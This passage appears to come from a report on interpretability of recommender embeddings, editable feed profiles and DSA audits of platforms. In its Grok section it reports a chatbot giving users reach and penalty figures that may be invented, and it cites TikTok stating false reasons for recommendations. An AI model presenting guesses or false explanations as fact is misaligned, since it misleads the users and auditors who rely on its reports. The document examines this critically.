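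The second column of results matters more for an individual. The autoencoder nearly always found a "new parent" direction, but it estimated how much of each pattern a user had only slightly better than independent component analysis did. Even a linear method fitted to the correct answers reached only 0.78, so some of the information was missing from the embeddings or stored in a form that a linear method cannot read.

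The test also suited the method, because the researchers generated every history by mixing a few patterns, as the theory assumes. Real people's behaviour may not fit that assumption as well.

### Finding new parents among real shoppers

For a test on real people, the team used a public dataset of 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 US consumers, who had shared their histories with researchers and answered a survey about events in their lives. The team divided the histories into six-month periods, counted purchases in 1,864 categories, and compressed each period's counts to 128 numbers. The autoencoder split these into 512 features, of which about 23 were active at a time.

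The researchers searched for people who had become parents or moved house in 2021. For each event, they took as many users from the top of the ranking as had reported the event, then compared the share of those users who had reported it with the share in the whole group. On average, the searches found 5.30 times as many users who had reported the event as random selection would have.

That average doesn't show how often a result is wrong. Of the 4,373 people in this test, 226 (5.2%) had become parents and 21.5% had moved. The figure for movers cannot exceed 1 / 0.215 = 4.65, so the figure for new parents must be at least 5.95, and at least 31% of the top 226 were new parents. Unless the search for movers did worse than chance, the share can't have been much above half, so an analyst who treated all 226 as new parents would have been wrong about roughly half of them or more.

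The autoencoder's search was weaker over the whole ranking, with an AUC of 0.715. Independent component analysis reached 0.713, which was not significantly different statistically, but it did less well than the autoencoder at the top of the list, with 4.75 times the base rate. The autoencoder's search also gave a score of zero to 12% of the people it was meant to find.

The searches used purchases from 2021 onwards, so they detected events that had already begun to affect people's shopping and did not predict future ones. The researchers also left out divorce, job changes and other events because too few people reported them or they did not correlate with changes in what people bought. The results therefore provide little evidence about life events that affect purchases less.

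### Finding audiences in film embeddings

The team trained two transformers on the MovieLens film ratings and searched their embeddings for 32 audiences, such as fans of Quentin Tarantino. The autoencoder and K-means ranked users about equally well, but the autoencoder gave a score to 98% of the people in each audience on average, compared with 81–85% for K-means. Its features also repeated one another less. The five K-means features that best described fans of *Jurassic Park* were all kinds of comedy, whereas the autoencoder's covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

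The researchers also searched for 14 groups defined by age, gender or occupation, using labels that were used nowhere else in the system. The average AUC was only 0.58 for one transformer and 0.60 for the other. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 gives a balanced accuracy of about 57% at best. The gender probes in the previous section reached 71–75% on film embeddings. The comparison is rough because some of the 14 groups may be harder to identify than gender, but an operator interested in one named trait will probably learn more from a probe.

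The researchers built the embeddings for all of these experiments from synthetic or public data rather than using Amazon's production system, so the results don't show what Amazon's recommender has learned about its customers.

### The privacy risk of searchable embeddings

The Amazon team argues that named features could help with auditing because they show which behavioural signals an embedding contains. It also warns that the same method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, including recent life events. Inferring a trait this way requires the embeddings and the histories of the example users, but no list of people who have disclosed the trait.

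This removes a practical barrier that limits the use of probes. An employee could type "people who have recently become parents" or "people who are struggling with debt" and get a ranked list within seconds. The list may contain many mistakes, but everyone on it could still be shown the same advertisements or refused the same offers. Once the operator stores a "new parent" score for every user, it has turned an encoded attribute into something close to a recorded label.

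The paper points out that an operator can also use the names to detect sensitive features and remove them. A probe can do this with an ordinary embedding too, by finding a direction to erase, if the operator has enough labelled users, so the paper goes too far in claiming that it isn't possible. An autoencoder is more useful than a probe for sensitive features that the operator didn't know to look for. The operator could reduce the risk by letting auditors see the names of the features and the number of users with each, while blocking searches for individuals.

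### Changing a feature to see whether recommendations change

A named feature can show that an embedding encodes some information, but not that the recommender uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's weight, rebuild the embedding and run the rest of the recommender on the result.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to transformers trained on films and music. They matched each film genre to the feature that correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single number in the original layer. Other features corresponded to Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series and films from the 1980s, although the autoencoder's training data did not include titles, languages or dates.

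Raising one user's science-fiction feature to 5 made every recommended film science fiction, but 5 is higher than most values in real data. For another user, whose recommendations were all science fiction, setting the feature to 0 removed some of the films. Setting it to −2 removed all of them, but real values are never negative. The result at 0 is the most relevant to an audit because it shows what happens when the feature is absent. Some of the films remained, which suggests that the recommendations also drew on other evidence of this user's taste.

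Across all users, changes of up to 2 in either direction usually reduced the accuracy and variety of recommendations by less than 10%. Probes trained on genre labels identified genres much better than the features did, with an average correlation of 0.7, but the two methods were about equally good at changing the recommendations. The autoencoder did worse on children's films and better on westerns.

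The type of recommender matters too. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, placed an autoencoder inside recommenders that compress a user's history into an embedding and then expand it into a score for every item. With 32 active features, one of these recommenders, ELSA, still found 95% as many of the users' held-out films as the original. To steer it, the researchers mixed a chosen feature into the user's existing weights:

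new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × chosen feature

The method first scales the old weights to add up to 1. With α at 0.15, boosting a "David Lynch" feature for a fan of classic Hollywood added *Mulholland Drive* to the list without discarding the user's other interests. But on the other recommender, MultVAE, boosting the most representative feature for a tag failed completely, because many tags shared the same features. So an audit method that works on one design may fail on another, even when both use the same viewing histories.

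### An autoencoder that preserves predictions

An accurately rebuilt embedding can still change someone's recommendations. If the error lies in a direction that affects no item's score, the order stays the same. An error of the same size in a direction that separates two closely ranked films can swap them. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added the recommender's predictions to the loss:

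loss = α × embedding error + β × prediction error + sparsity penalty

The prediction error is the average squared difference between the scores from the original embeddings and those from the rebuilt ones. α sets the importance of the embedding error. The recommender stays fixed while the autoencoder is trained.

With β at zero, the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original recommendations poorly. Increasing β helped, but the gains levelled off and more features became active at once, which made them harder to interpret. The features were most coherent at intermediate values of β. An auditor therefore has to trade off features that are easy to name against features that reproduce what the recommender does.

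Some features were very clear. In one film recommender, the 50 films with the highest weights for the comedy feature were all comedies, and the same was true for horror. For the crime feature, only 52% were crime films. Another feature tracked popularity instead of content. Raising a feature in Bob Dylan's embedding put him among the top 30 recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal. This shows that the recommender responds to the feature, but also that an operator could use features to promote an artist or advertiser to people with no previous interest in them.

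### A nested autoencoder and an experiment on gender

In a large autoencoder, a specialised feature can take over part of a general one. If "summer dresses" absorbs some of what "women's clothing" represented, the general feature no longer appears for people who buy summer dresses, and an auditor who relies on its name would miss them. A nested design called a Matryoshka autoencoder discourages this. Its first five features have to rebuild the embedding as well as they can without the rest, as do its first ten, and so on. Early features therefore tend to be broad and later ones more specific.

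*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) describes a small Tel Aviv University project that tried this on public Amazon Fashion data. The researchers split 20-number product embeddings into 50 features, and a language model's labels linked six of them to women's clothing and shoes. They then multiplied the weights of these six features by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users.

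| Change to the six features | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with original top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Increased by half | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Reduced by half | 52% | 32% | 97% |

One percentage point of a 50-product list is half a product per user. The researchers did not test six random features for comparison, so they cannot rule out a similar effect from other changes of this size. They describe the result as causal evidence of a "gender-sensitive axis", but they also found that reducing the features mainly removed items such as bras and lingerie, and suggested that the features represent tastes for particular kinds of clothing. A recommender could respond to those tastes without representing the shopper's gender.

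### Tests so far and production systems

All five studies were offline and used public or synthetic data, although some of the researchers work for Amazon, Sber or Recombee, a company that sells recommendation software. The embeddings and feature lists were mostly small.

| Study | Data | Numbers per embedding | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon team | Purchases | 128 | 512 |
| The Amazon team | Films | 256 | 1,024 |
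| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Films, music | 64 | 2,048 |
| Spišák and colleagues | Films | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Arviv and colleagues | Films | 20 | 22 |
| Arviv and colleagues | Music | 100 | 70 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Fashion | 20 | 50 |

A live platform would raise problems that didn't arise in these experiments. In a system like ByteDance's, embeddings can change every few minutes, so the operator would have to check how long its features and their names stayed valid. If it retrained the recommender from scratch, it would probably need a new autoencoder and new names. It would also have to match the old and new versions of a feature such as "new parent" to tell whether the recommender had become better at detecting new parents.

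### Random directions and patterns the method cannot recover

An autoencoder can score well on tests even if its features have little to do with the model it is meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models but kept the feature directions close to random starting points. These autoencoders preserved the language model's behaviour about as well as normal ones, and sometimes better. When the directions stayed completely random, small groups of features were only 3–8% worse than those from normal autoencoders at predicting known concepts. With enough features, some random directions will lie close to almost any direction, so good scores on such tests don't show that the autoencoder has found the model's own patterns.

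The Amazon team answered this by including the nearly random version in its synthetic test, where it could compare features with the true patterns. The nearly random autoencoder performed about as well as the normal one only when there were many more features than numbers in the embedding, such as 300 features for 16 numbers, or about 19 per number. On the team's real datasets the ratio was only four, so it did not repeat the comparison there. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it relies on synthetic users whose behaviour fits the theory. An operator could run the comparison on its own embeddings by training a second autoencoder with nearly random directions, which would take fairly little computation.

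Another objection is theoretical. Cui, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that a sparse autoencoder may generally fail to recover the true features in full, because some shrink or vanish. The sparsity penalty can cause this even with a single feature. If the feature's true weight is a and the recovered weight is w, the loss is (a − w)² + λw, which is smallest at w = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, a true weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25, and any weight below 0.05 becomes zero. During Maya's first days at home, her embedding might have only a very small weight for parenthood, which the autoencoder would discard.

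The same theory shows that recovery is complete when the true features are extremely sparse, meaning that each embedding combines very few of them. The synthetic users had no more than six patterns each, but nobody knows the number for real people. Counting the active features in a trained autoencoder doesn't give that number, because the count depends on the λ the researchers chose. Cui and colleagues also propose a reweighted autoencoder that recovers the features better.

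### Split features and unreliable names

Autoencoders can also divide one pattern into several features. New parents might be split between a "buys nappies" feature and a "buys prams" feature, so an auditor who checked only the nappy feature would undercount them. In one of the synthetic tests, a typical feature had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the pattern it matched best. Merging features with similar directions raised this to about 0.70. On real data it is harder to know which features to merge, because two features that look alike may represent different groups. Instead of merging, the Amazon team chose settings that kept the features' directions far apart.

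An autoencoder can also split a broad trait across several features. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' tests, the feature that best matched horror was active for 89% of horror films, but the one for drama was active for only 37% of dramas. A single number in the original model matched pop music better than any of the autoencoder's features, each of which covered only part of the genre. A trait shared by half of all users, such as gender, might be spread over many features with names like "action films" and "romantic comedies". The list would then contain no feature called "gender" even if the embeddings encoded it well.

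The names depend on the language model. When the Amazon team replaced Claude with Llama 3.3 70B in one run, the autoencoder's lead over independent component analysis in the life-event searches fell from 0.32 times the base rate to about 0.03. Llama also gave nearly every feature a confidence score of about 0.92, so the filter for doubtful names stopped working. With Claude, about a third of the film features scored below the threshold and were left out of the searches. Some of them may have been meaningful but impossible to describe from the titles and genres the model was given. In Maya's case, a feature for watching at three in the morning might get no sensible name if the summaries left out the time of day.

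A plausible label can also oversimplify a feature. Alfasi and colleagues' language model labelled one feature as women's clothing, although the products with the highest weights for it were scattered across the embedding space. They warn that labels can reflect the language model's own biases and suggest adding human checks. A label based only on the ten strongest examples may also fail to describe people with moderate weights, who may have something else in common. An auditor could test a label by choosing users with a range of weights, asking them whether it fits or checking their histories, and calculating how many it describes correctly.

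### What remains after the split

Even a good autoencoder leaves part of each embedding unexplained. In the Amazon team's tests, the features missed about 7.5% of the variation in the shopping embeddings and 3–4% in the film embeddings. Using fewer features per example makes the list easier to read but leaves more unexplained. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that the unexplained share rose from 4% with about 102 active features per example to 32% with about nine.

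An autoencoder can explain more than 99% of the variation in user embeddings and still miss a rare trait entirely. Suppose the total variation, measured as the average squared distance from the mean embedding, is 1. If 2% of users are new parents and parenthood moves their embeddings by 0.5, it accounts for only 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5² = 0.0049, or about 0.5% of the total. If the operator has labels from some new parents, it can check for this by subtracting the rebuilt embeddings from the originals and training a probe on the difference. If the probe can still identify new parents, the list of features is missing part of what the embedding reveals about Maya.

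## Explanations and editable profiles shown to users

Several platforms now show users a list of their interests in ordinary words and let them edit it. Maya, the new parent, might open such a list and find "babies" near the top. That entry may not affect her recommendations, depending on how the operator produced the list.

### Three ways to arrive at "babies"

An after-the-fact explanation is a reason that a separate program adds after the ranking model has made a recommendation. Suppose Maya's feed contains a life insurance video marked "because you watch parenting videos". The program may have searched her history for something that seemed to fit, while the ranking model may have scored the video highly for another reason, such as its popularity in her city.

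A behavioural summary is a list of topics that a program compiles from what someone has watched or liked. A language model could read the titles of Maya's last 200 videos and return "babies, live music, cookery". The summary could describe her viewing perfectly even if the recommender never receives it.

A working profile is a text or list that the ranking model receives as an input. If p is the profile and v is a video, the simplest version is

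score = f(p, v)

Nothing else about Maya enters this calculation, so any difference between her scores and another user's must come from something in p. That makes the profile faithful by construction. But if the model also receives her history h and her embedding u, the calculation becomes

score = f(p, h, u, v)

and Maya could delete "babies" from p and still get baby videos because of h and u.

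A model that received only the profile could still infer things the profile didn't state. A language model could easily infer from "prams, lullabies, videos at three in the morning" that Maya had a newborn. She could therefore read everything the system had been given about her without seeing everything it had inferred.

### What the current tools show and accept

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool called Your Algorithm on 10 December, at first only for Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of their topics and can add topics or enter ones they want to see less of.

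Instagram describes these entries both as topics it thinks the user is interested in and as topics "influencing the posts and recommendations you see". A summary of the user's behaviour would justify the first description. To justify the second, Instagram would have to know that the recommender responds to the topics. It attaches labels such as "From Running" to posts it recommended because of a listed interest, so some recommendations apparently depend on the list. If 20 of the 100 posts in Maya's feed had such a label, the list would not explain the other 80.

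Facebook got its own version on 13 October 2026. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that users can manage a list of topics and describe in their own words what they liked or disliked about a post. Large language models interpret the text, and recommendations can change within the same session. Meta combines the text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", which it infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, so the list is one input among many. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, last updated in June, adds that several models work together and that their inputs change frequently.

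Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users adjust their feeds with requests that expire. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the first version, Dear Algo, in February. A user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request lasts three days, and other people can apply it to their own feeds by reposting it. Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) later announced a private version, Your Algo, which lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

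A request can affect recommendations after it expires. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. If Maya asked to see posts about infant sleep for three days and responded to 40 of them, those responses would still be in her history on the fourth day.

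YouTube's Custom Feeds keep users' prompts separate from the ordinary feed. *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in September that people could save separate feeds for different interests, moods or routines. By late October, viewers could have three, or eight with a Premium subscription (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). A prompt expires after 30 days without use. Engadget's *YouTube now lets you offload your playlist curation to AI* noted that an earlier version required users to turn on their search and watch history, so the prompt probably supplemented their past behaviour instead of replacing it. Maya also can't learn from a cookery feed she creates why her Home page is full of prams.

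HotNews' *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”* ("Social networks want to give us a 'gift'") describes tools on Spotify and TikTok. Spotify's Taste Profile shows listeners how the service interprets their tastes and lets them request changes in their own words. TikTok's Manage Topics has sliders for broad categories such as sport and food, and the algorithm keeps learning from what people do after they move a slider. According to Trattner, TikTok says these controls don't eliminate a subject entirely.

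The companies also decide which requests to accept. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram's tool can't give people more posts from accounts they follow. A reporter testing the tool for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) got an error message after entering "ads" as something to see less of, but the tool accepted "sponsored content".

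### Whether the labels are right

The same reporter added "snowboarding" and soon got a video with that label that showed freestyle skiing. The label was wrong about the video, but it may have correctly explained the recommendation, because Instagram could have misclassified the clip and recommended it for that reason. It is much harder to notice when a label fits the video but gives the wrong reason for the recommendation. A runner who sees "From Running" on a running video has no reason to doubt it, even if the system recommended the video because it came from a popular account.

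One clip can't establish an error rate. If people checked 400 labelled posts and found that 60 had the wrong topic, the estimated error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. That would measure how well Instagram classifies posts, but not how often a post's topic was the reason Instagram recommended it.

Users have little information they can use to check an explanation. For *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 examples of labels, menus and settings that explain or control what people see on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn.

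| | Recommendations | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 114 | 67 |
| Visible beside the post or advertisement | 9% | 36% |
| Linked to a history, log or public repository | 7% | 25% |

The remaining 29 examples concerned moderation. Only 2% of the examples about recommendations gave users a way to contest a decision. Only 9% of the examples across all three groups stated how widely a choice would apply or how long it would last. The study recorded what the apps displayed and did not test whether it was accurate. It does show that a user who doubted a recommendation's explanation would usually have no record to compare it with.

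### Grok's answers about reach

X users have asked Grok, the company's chatbot, whether X is suppressing their posts. *Dear X, Selective Legibility Is Not Transparency*, an online essay, reports that some users got the answer that they reached 65% fewer people than average, and others that X boosted their posts by 150% or more. A journalist who covers Gaza got a list of supposed penalties, including one for misinformation.

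Grok may have looked these figures up, inferred them from public information such as view counts, or generated something that sounded plausible. According to the essay, users can't tell which. The prompt suggested in the essay asks Grok to state whether its answer comes from an internal signal or an inference, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Grok would generate that statement the same way as the rest of the answer.

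Asking Grok the same question again might help a little. If it gave the same user a penalty of 20% in one answer and 70% in the next, it probably wasn't reading a stored value. Consistent answers would prove less, since a chatbot can repeat a guess. A record of Grok querying a specific database and receiving a specific number would be better evidence. X's Under the Hood page, by contrast, displays labels that X has stored.

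Even a stored penalty wouldn't show how many readers an account had lost, just as the 2023 multipliers for paying subscribers didn't show how many readers those subscribers had gained.

The essay calls for data that independent researchers can test, a proper way to appeal, and measurement to be kept separate from narration, so that each penalty corresponds to a verifiable signal. These demands are sensible, but elsewhere the essay treats Grok's answers as proof that X controls reach at its own discretion, and those answers are not good evidence if Grok may be guessing.

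### Recommenders that work from a readable profile

A recommender can be built to work from the same text it shows the user. A language model first reads Maya's history and writes a short profile, such as "Enjoys live music and simple cooking. Currently interested in newborn sleep." After Maya corrects the profile, a second model receives only that profile and a description of each candidate video, and scores how well they match.

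For speed, the operator could turn the profile into an embedding and retrieve videos by dot product. The embedding would still be unreadable, but the system would calculate it from the text alone, so editing the text would change the embedding.

This design loses detail because two people with the same profile get the same scores, even if one likes jazz in small clubs and the other likes stadium rock. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video app discussed earlier, a model built for long histories did better than one that received only each user's latest 256 interactions. A profile of a few sentences would probably lose even more of what helps predict behaviour. But it could help a new user, who can describe an interest before watching anything.

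To compare the two designs fairly, an operator would train both on the same histories, hide each user's latest choices, and measure how high each system ranks them. The result would depend on how long the profiles were and whether users had edited them. Measuring accuracy on past choices would also penalize some edits that worked. If Maya removed "babies" because she was tired of the subject, a system that applied her edit would be worse at predicting the baby videos she had been watching.

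An operator could try to keep both accuracy and control by mixing the two systems:

score = (1 − β) × match with the text + β × behavioural score

Suppose a baby video has a behavioural score of 0.8, and its match with the text falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when Maya deletes the sentence about newborns. A concert video scores 0.5 throughout.

| β | Baby video before the edit | Baby video after the edit | Which video ranks higher after the edit |
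|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Concert |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Concert |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Baby |

Maya would see the same text box in all three cases. Unless the operator disclosed β, she couldn't know how much her edit affected her recommendations. The program that writes the profile could read the same history the next night and add the sentence back, so the operator would also have to store her deletion.

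Readable profiles also create a privacy risk. Any employee with access can understand a recorded sentence about newborn sleep, but would need a probe to get the same information from Maya's embedding. HotNews adds that people have to reveal more about themselves to gain this control. A user might write "no baby videos, I had a miscarriage", giving the company health information that it might otherwise have had to guess.

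### The deletion test

An operator can test whether a listed topic affects a feed by deleting the topic while holding behaviour fixed. The operator replays a saved request from Maya twice, once with "babies" in her profile and once without it, using the same candidates, history, user embedding and model. People who haven't seen the platform's labels then count the baby videos in each feed, because the platform's own classifier could make the same mistakes in both.

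A few more replays help to interpret the result. These are possible numbers for a feed of 100 videos:

| Change to Maya's request | Baby videos |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| None, but with different random variation | 29 |
| "Cookery" deleted from the profile | 30 |
| "Babies" deleted from the profile | 12 |
| "Babies" deleted, and baby videos removed from the history | 3 |

Deleting the topic from Maya's profile removes 18 of the 30 baby videos from her feed, far more than random variation or an unrelated deletion does, so the profile affects the feed. Nine of the remaining 12 disappear only when the operator also edits her history, so the profile does not fully explain why she gets baby videos. The last three may be popular videos that anyone would see, or her stored embedding may still reflect what she watched.

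If the list were only a summary of the user's behaviour, deleting a topic from it should not change the feed. But an app's delete button may also send an instruction to show fewer baby videos, which would change the feed even if the list had played no part in earlier recommendations. Pressing the button therefore tests only whether the control works. To test whether the list described the recommender correctly, the operator has to remove the topic internally without sending that instruction.

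A list can also pass the test for every topic on it and still be incomplete. If 15 of Maya's 100 videos are about debt but "debt" is not on her list, deleting topics from the list won't show why she gets those videos.

Outside researchers can't replay Maya's request, but they can create many accounts with the same scripted history and delete the topic from a random half. Suppose the share of baby videos varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 accounts in each half, the standard error of the difference would be 10 × √(2/100), or about 1.4 points, so the researchers could reliably detect a five-point fall. They would have to collect the feeds soon after the deletion, before the accounts' different recommendations led to different histories.

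How long an instruction's effect lasts needs its own test. Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Suppose Maya's instruction lowers the score of baby videos by 0.20, and each baby video she watches afterwards raises it by 0.05. Watching four would cancel her instruction, perhaps without her noticing. A tester could remove a topic from several accounts, have only some of them watch related videos, and check whether the topic returns sooner for those accounts than for the others.

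How long a user's choice should last depends on what the platform said the control would do. Trattner distinguishes reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He would let a "show less" preference adapt to later behaviour, but wants a pause or exclusion to last for its stated time unless the user changes it. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend feedback tools with swift, direct and lasting effects. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, but it doesn't generally require them to offer a full reset.

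### Whether imperfect controls are worth having

The argument for these tools is that a control can help someone who doesn't know how it works. A woman who has had a miscarriage may want to stop seeing baby videos, and a button that removes 18 out of 30 would be an improvement. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that recommendations made people's relationship with the system one-sided, because it learned from what they tapped and watched but gave them little chance to say what they wanted. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) quotes him as suggesting that this is part of why people feel uneasy about social media.

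The same article predicts that people won't use the tool and that it will serve mainly to reassure them. HotNews warns that people may ask for long documentaries because they think they ought to watch them, then return to the ordinary feed when they are tired, and that platforms could cite this as proof that users prefer the company's choices. Neither article gives usage figures. An operator could check these predictions by measuring how many people edit their topics and whether those who do are more satisfied months later.

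Even if few people use the tools, they could still be useful to those who rely on them. The more serious objection is that an editable list can mislead people about what the system has inferred. Maya might delete "babies", see fewer baby videos, and conclude that the company no longer treats her as a parent. But her embedding could still encode parenthood, and the recommender could still use it to choose life insurance videos. Her edits might even add to what the company knows. The Blaze's *Hate your Facebook feed?* (2026) warns that the interests people enter on Facebook also show Meta which advertisements they are likely to click.

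An operator could avoid most of this confusion by changing the wording. "Topics you can adjust" would be accurate for a behavioural summary with working controls. Instagram's phrase, "What's shaping your algorithm", would need support from deletion tests and a statement of what else affects the feed. When Maya removes a topic, the app could tell her that it will recommend fewer videos about babies for 30 days, but will keep her viewing history and still use it for other recommendations.

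## What independent auditors and regulators examine

If Instagram tells Maya, the new parent, which topics shape her feed, she has to trust the company unless an outsider checks. *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by eleven researchers, defines an audit as a rigorous, systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or norms about an AI system (cited in Guillaud, *Auditer l'IA*, 2026).

An audit needs a question, a standard for judging the answer, evidence, an examiner and a consequence. The review of Meta's housing advertisements had all five. The question was whether each advertisement reached a representative audience, and the settlement set the percentages that Meta had to achieve. Meta supplied the totals, Guidehouse checked them, and the government could go back to court if Meta broke the agreement. The researchers who ran Phoenix for X had no published standard for judging the results,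 and no particular consequence would have followed if they had found a problem.

The kind of evidence examined matters as much as who examines it. Suppose an operator promises not to use recent parenthood to choose advertisements. An auditor who reads the company's policies and the list of inputs to its model would find no field for parenthood, and might conclude that the operator keeps its promise. If the auditor instead compared the advertisements that different accounts receive, they might find that accounts with Maya's viewing habits get far more advertisements for life insurance. To learn whether the model represents parenthood and relies on it, an auditor would have to examine the model's internal numbers with a probe and then change them.

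### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling as the GDPR defines it.

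Neither article requires a platform to list what its model has inferred. "We recommend videos based on what you watch" could be a true and fairly clear description of a main parameter, but Maya couldn't learn from it whether the model can identify new parents.

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall result is not positive, the platform has to report how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The European Commission receives the audit and can open an investigation.

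### What auditors tested at four platforms

The first audits came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compared the recommender tests at six companies. The auditors approached the same two articles quite differently.

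| Platform and auditor | Users' options (Article 27) | Feed without profiling (Article 38) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and inspected code | Inspected code, and compared results before and after switching off profiling |
| Facebook, EY | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | Checked that the option existed |
| TikTok, KPMG | Could not confirm that the options had worked throughout the period | Assessed the design of the feed, and noted that it used location |
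| X, FTI Consulting | Relied on public and internal documents | Did the same, with less testing than planned because experts were unavailable |

YouTube's auditor ran the strongest tests, because it checked whether changing a setting changed the recommendations. But it didn't publish how much they changed. The auditor could truthfully conclude that a setting had an influence whether changing it replaced two of Maya's 100 videos or 80.

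A before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence of compliance with Article 38. Maya's feed could change when she switches off profiling and still draw on her viewing history. An auditor could instead compare the non-profiled feeds of two accounts, one with Maya's history and one with a cyclist's, opened at the same time and place. If the feeds repeatedly differed by more than random variation would explain, the system would probably still be using the accounts' histories.

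A different firm, BDO, did the next audit of X, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. According to BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the auditors checked compliance with Article 27 by questioning staff, reading X's terms and public documentation, and confirming that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. The published steps don't include comparing what the two tabs show. BDO gave X a positive conclusion on all three parts of Article 27 and didn't fail it on Article 38.

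None of the published procedures described here included examining user embeddings or testing whether they encode a trait. The auditors may have done more than the public can see, because companies publish redacted versions of the audit reports. Some auditors, including those of YouTube, Pinterest and Snap, inspected code. Code inspection could show whether a setting is connected to the recommender, but not what the model has inferred about Maya.

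### Age and sensitive traits

YouTube's auditor came closest to examining an inferred trait. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors, and the auditor checked YouTube's system for telling minors from adults. It reported "reasonable accuracy" but, as Solarova and colleagues point out, published no accuracy figure, so readers can't tell how often the system misses minors. Meta's auditor relied on users' stated ages.

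Article 26(3) also bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as religion or sexual orientation. YouTube's auditor confirmed that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories, and BDO found none among X's targeting options. TikTok's auditor tested a filter that blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords. Meta's auditor relied partly on contracts that made whoever controlled an advertiser's data responsible for it.

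All these checks concern what an advertiser can request or upload. Ali and colleagues' experiments on Facebook had already shown that a platform's delivery system can send ads with the same target audience to very different groups. If embeddings encode religion, a delivery model could use that information even if no advertiser asked to target by religion. The positive conclusions on Article 26(3) therefore provide little evidence about inferred traits.

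Auditors who rely on a platform's explanations also run the risk that those explanations are false. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

### Standards that platforms write themselves

The DSA doesn't define terms such as "main parameters" precisely, so several platforms gave their auditors definitions. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", namely information about users, content and interactions. Snap defined them as the "primary factors" that determine its recommendations. Under TikTok's definition, an auditor could accept a list of three very general entries.

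Facebook defined "directly and easily accessible" options as ones with intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points. Its auditor concluded that the options met the requirement but, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, didn't explain how it reached that conclusion or say whether it used any data. On 5 May 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram over the same requirement because it was concerned that manipulative design might stop people from choosing a feed without profiling (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator hasn't established a breach, and the interface may have changed since the audit. Even so, a test with ordinary users would have been better evidence in 2024 than an auditor's impression.

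Auditors also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Solarova and colleagues found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged the limits of its tests, while other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. Readers could easily mistake KPMG's candor for evidence that TikTok is worse than the other platforms.

### Why nearly every platform fails overall

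In the second round of DSA audits, published in late 2025, auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports (Compact, 2026). But KPMG (2026) calculated that only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% the year before. KPMG staff wrote the Compact article, and the firm itself audits platforms under the DSA.

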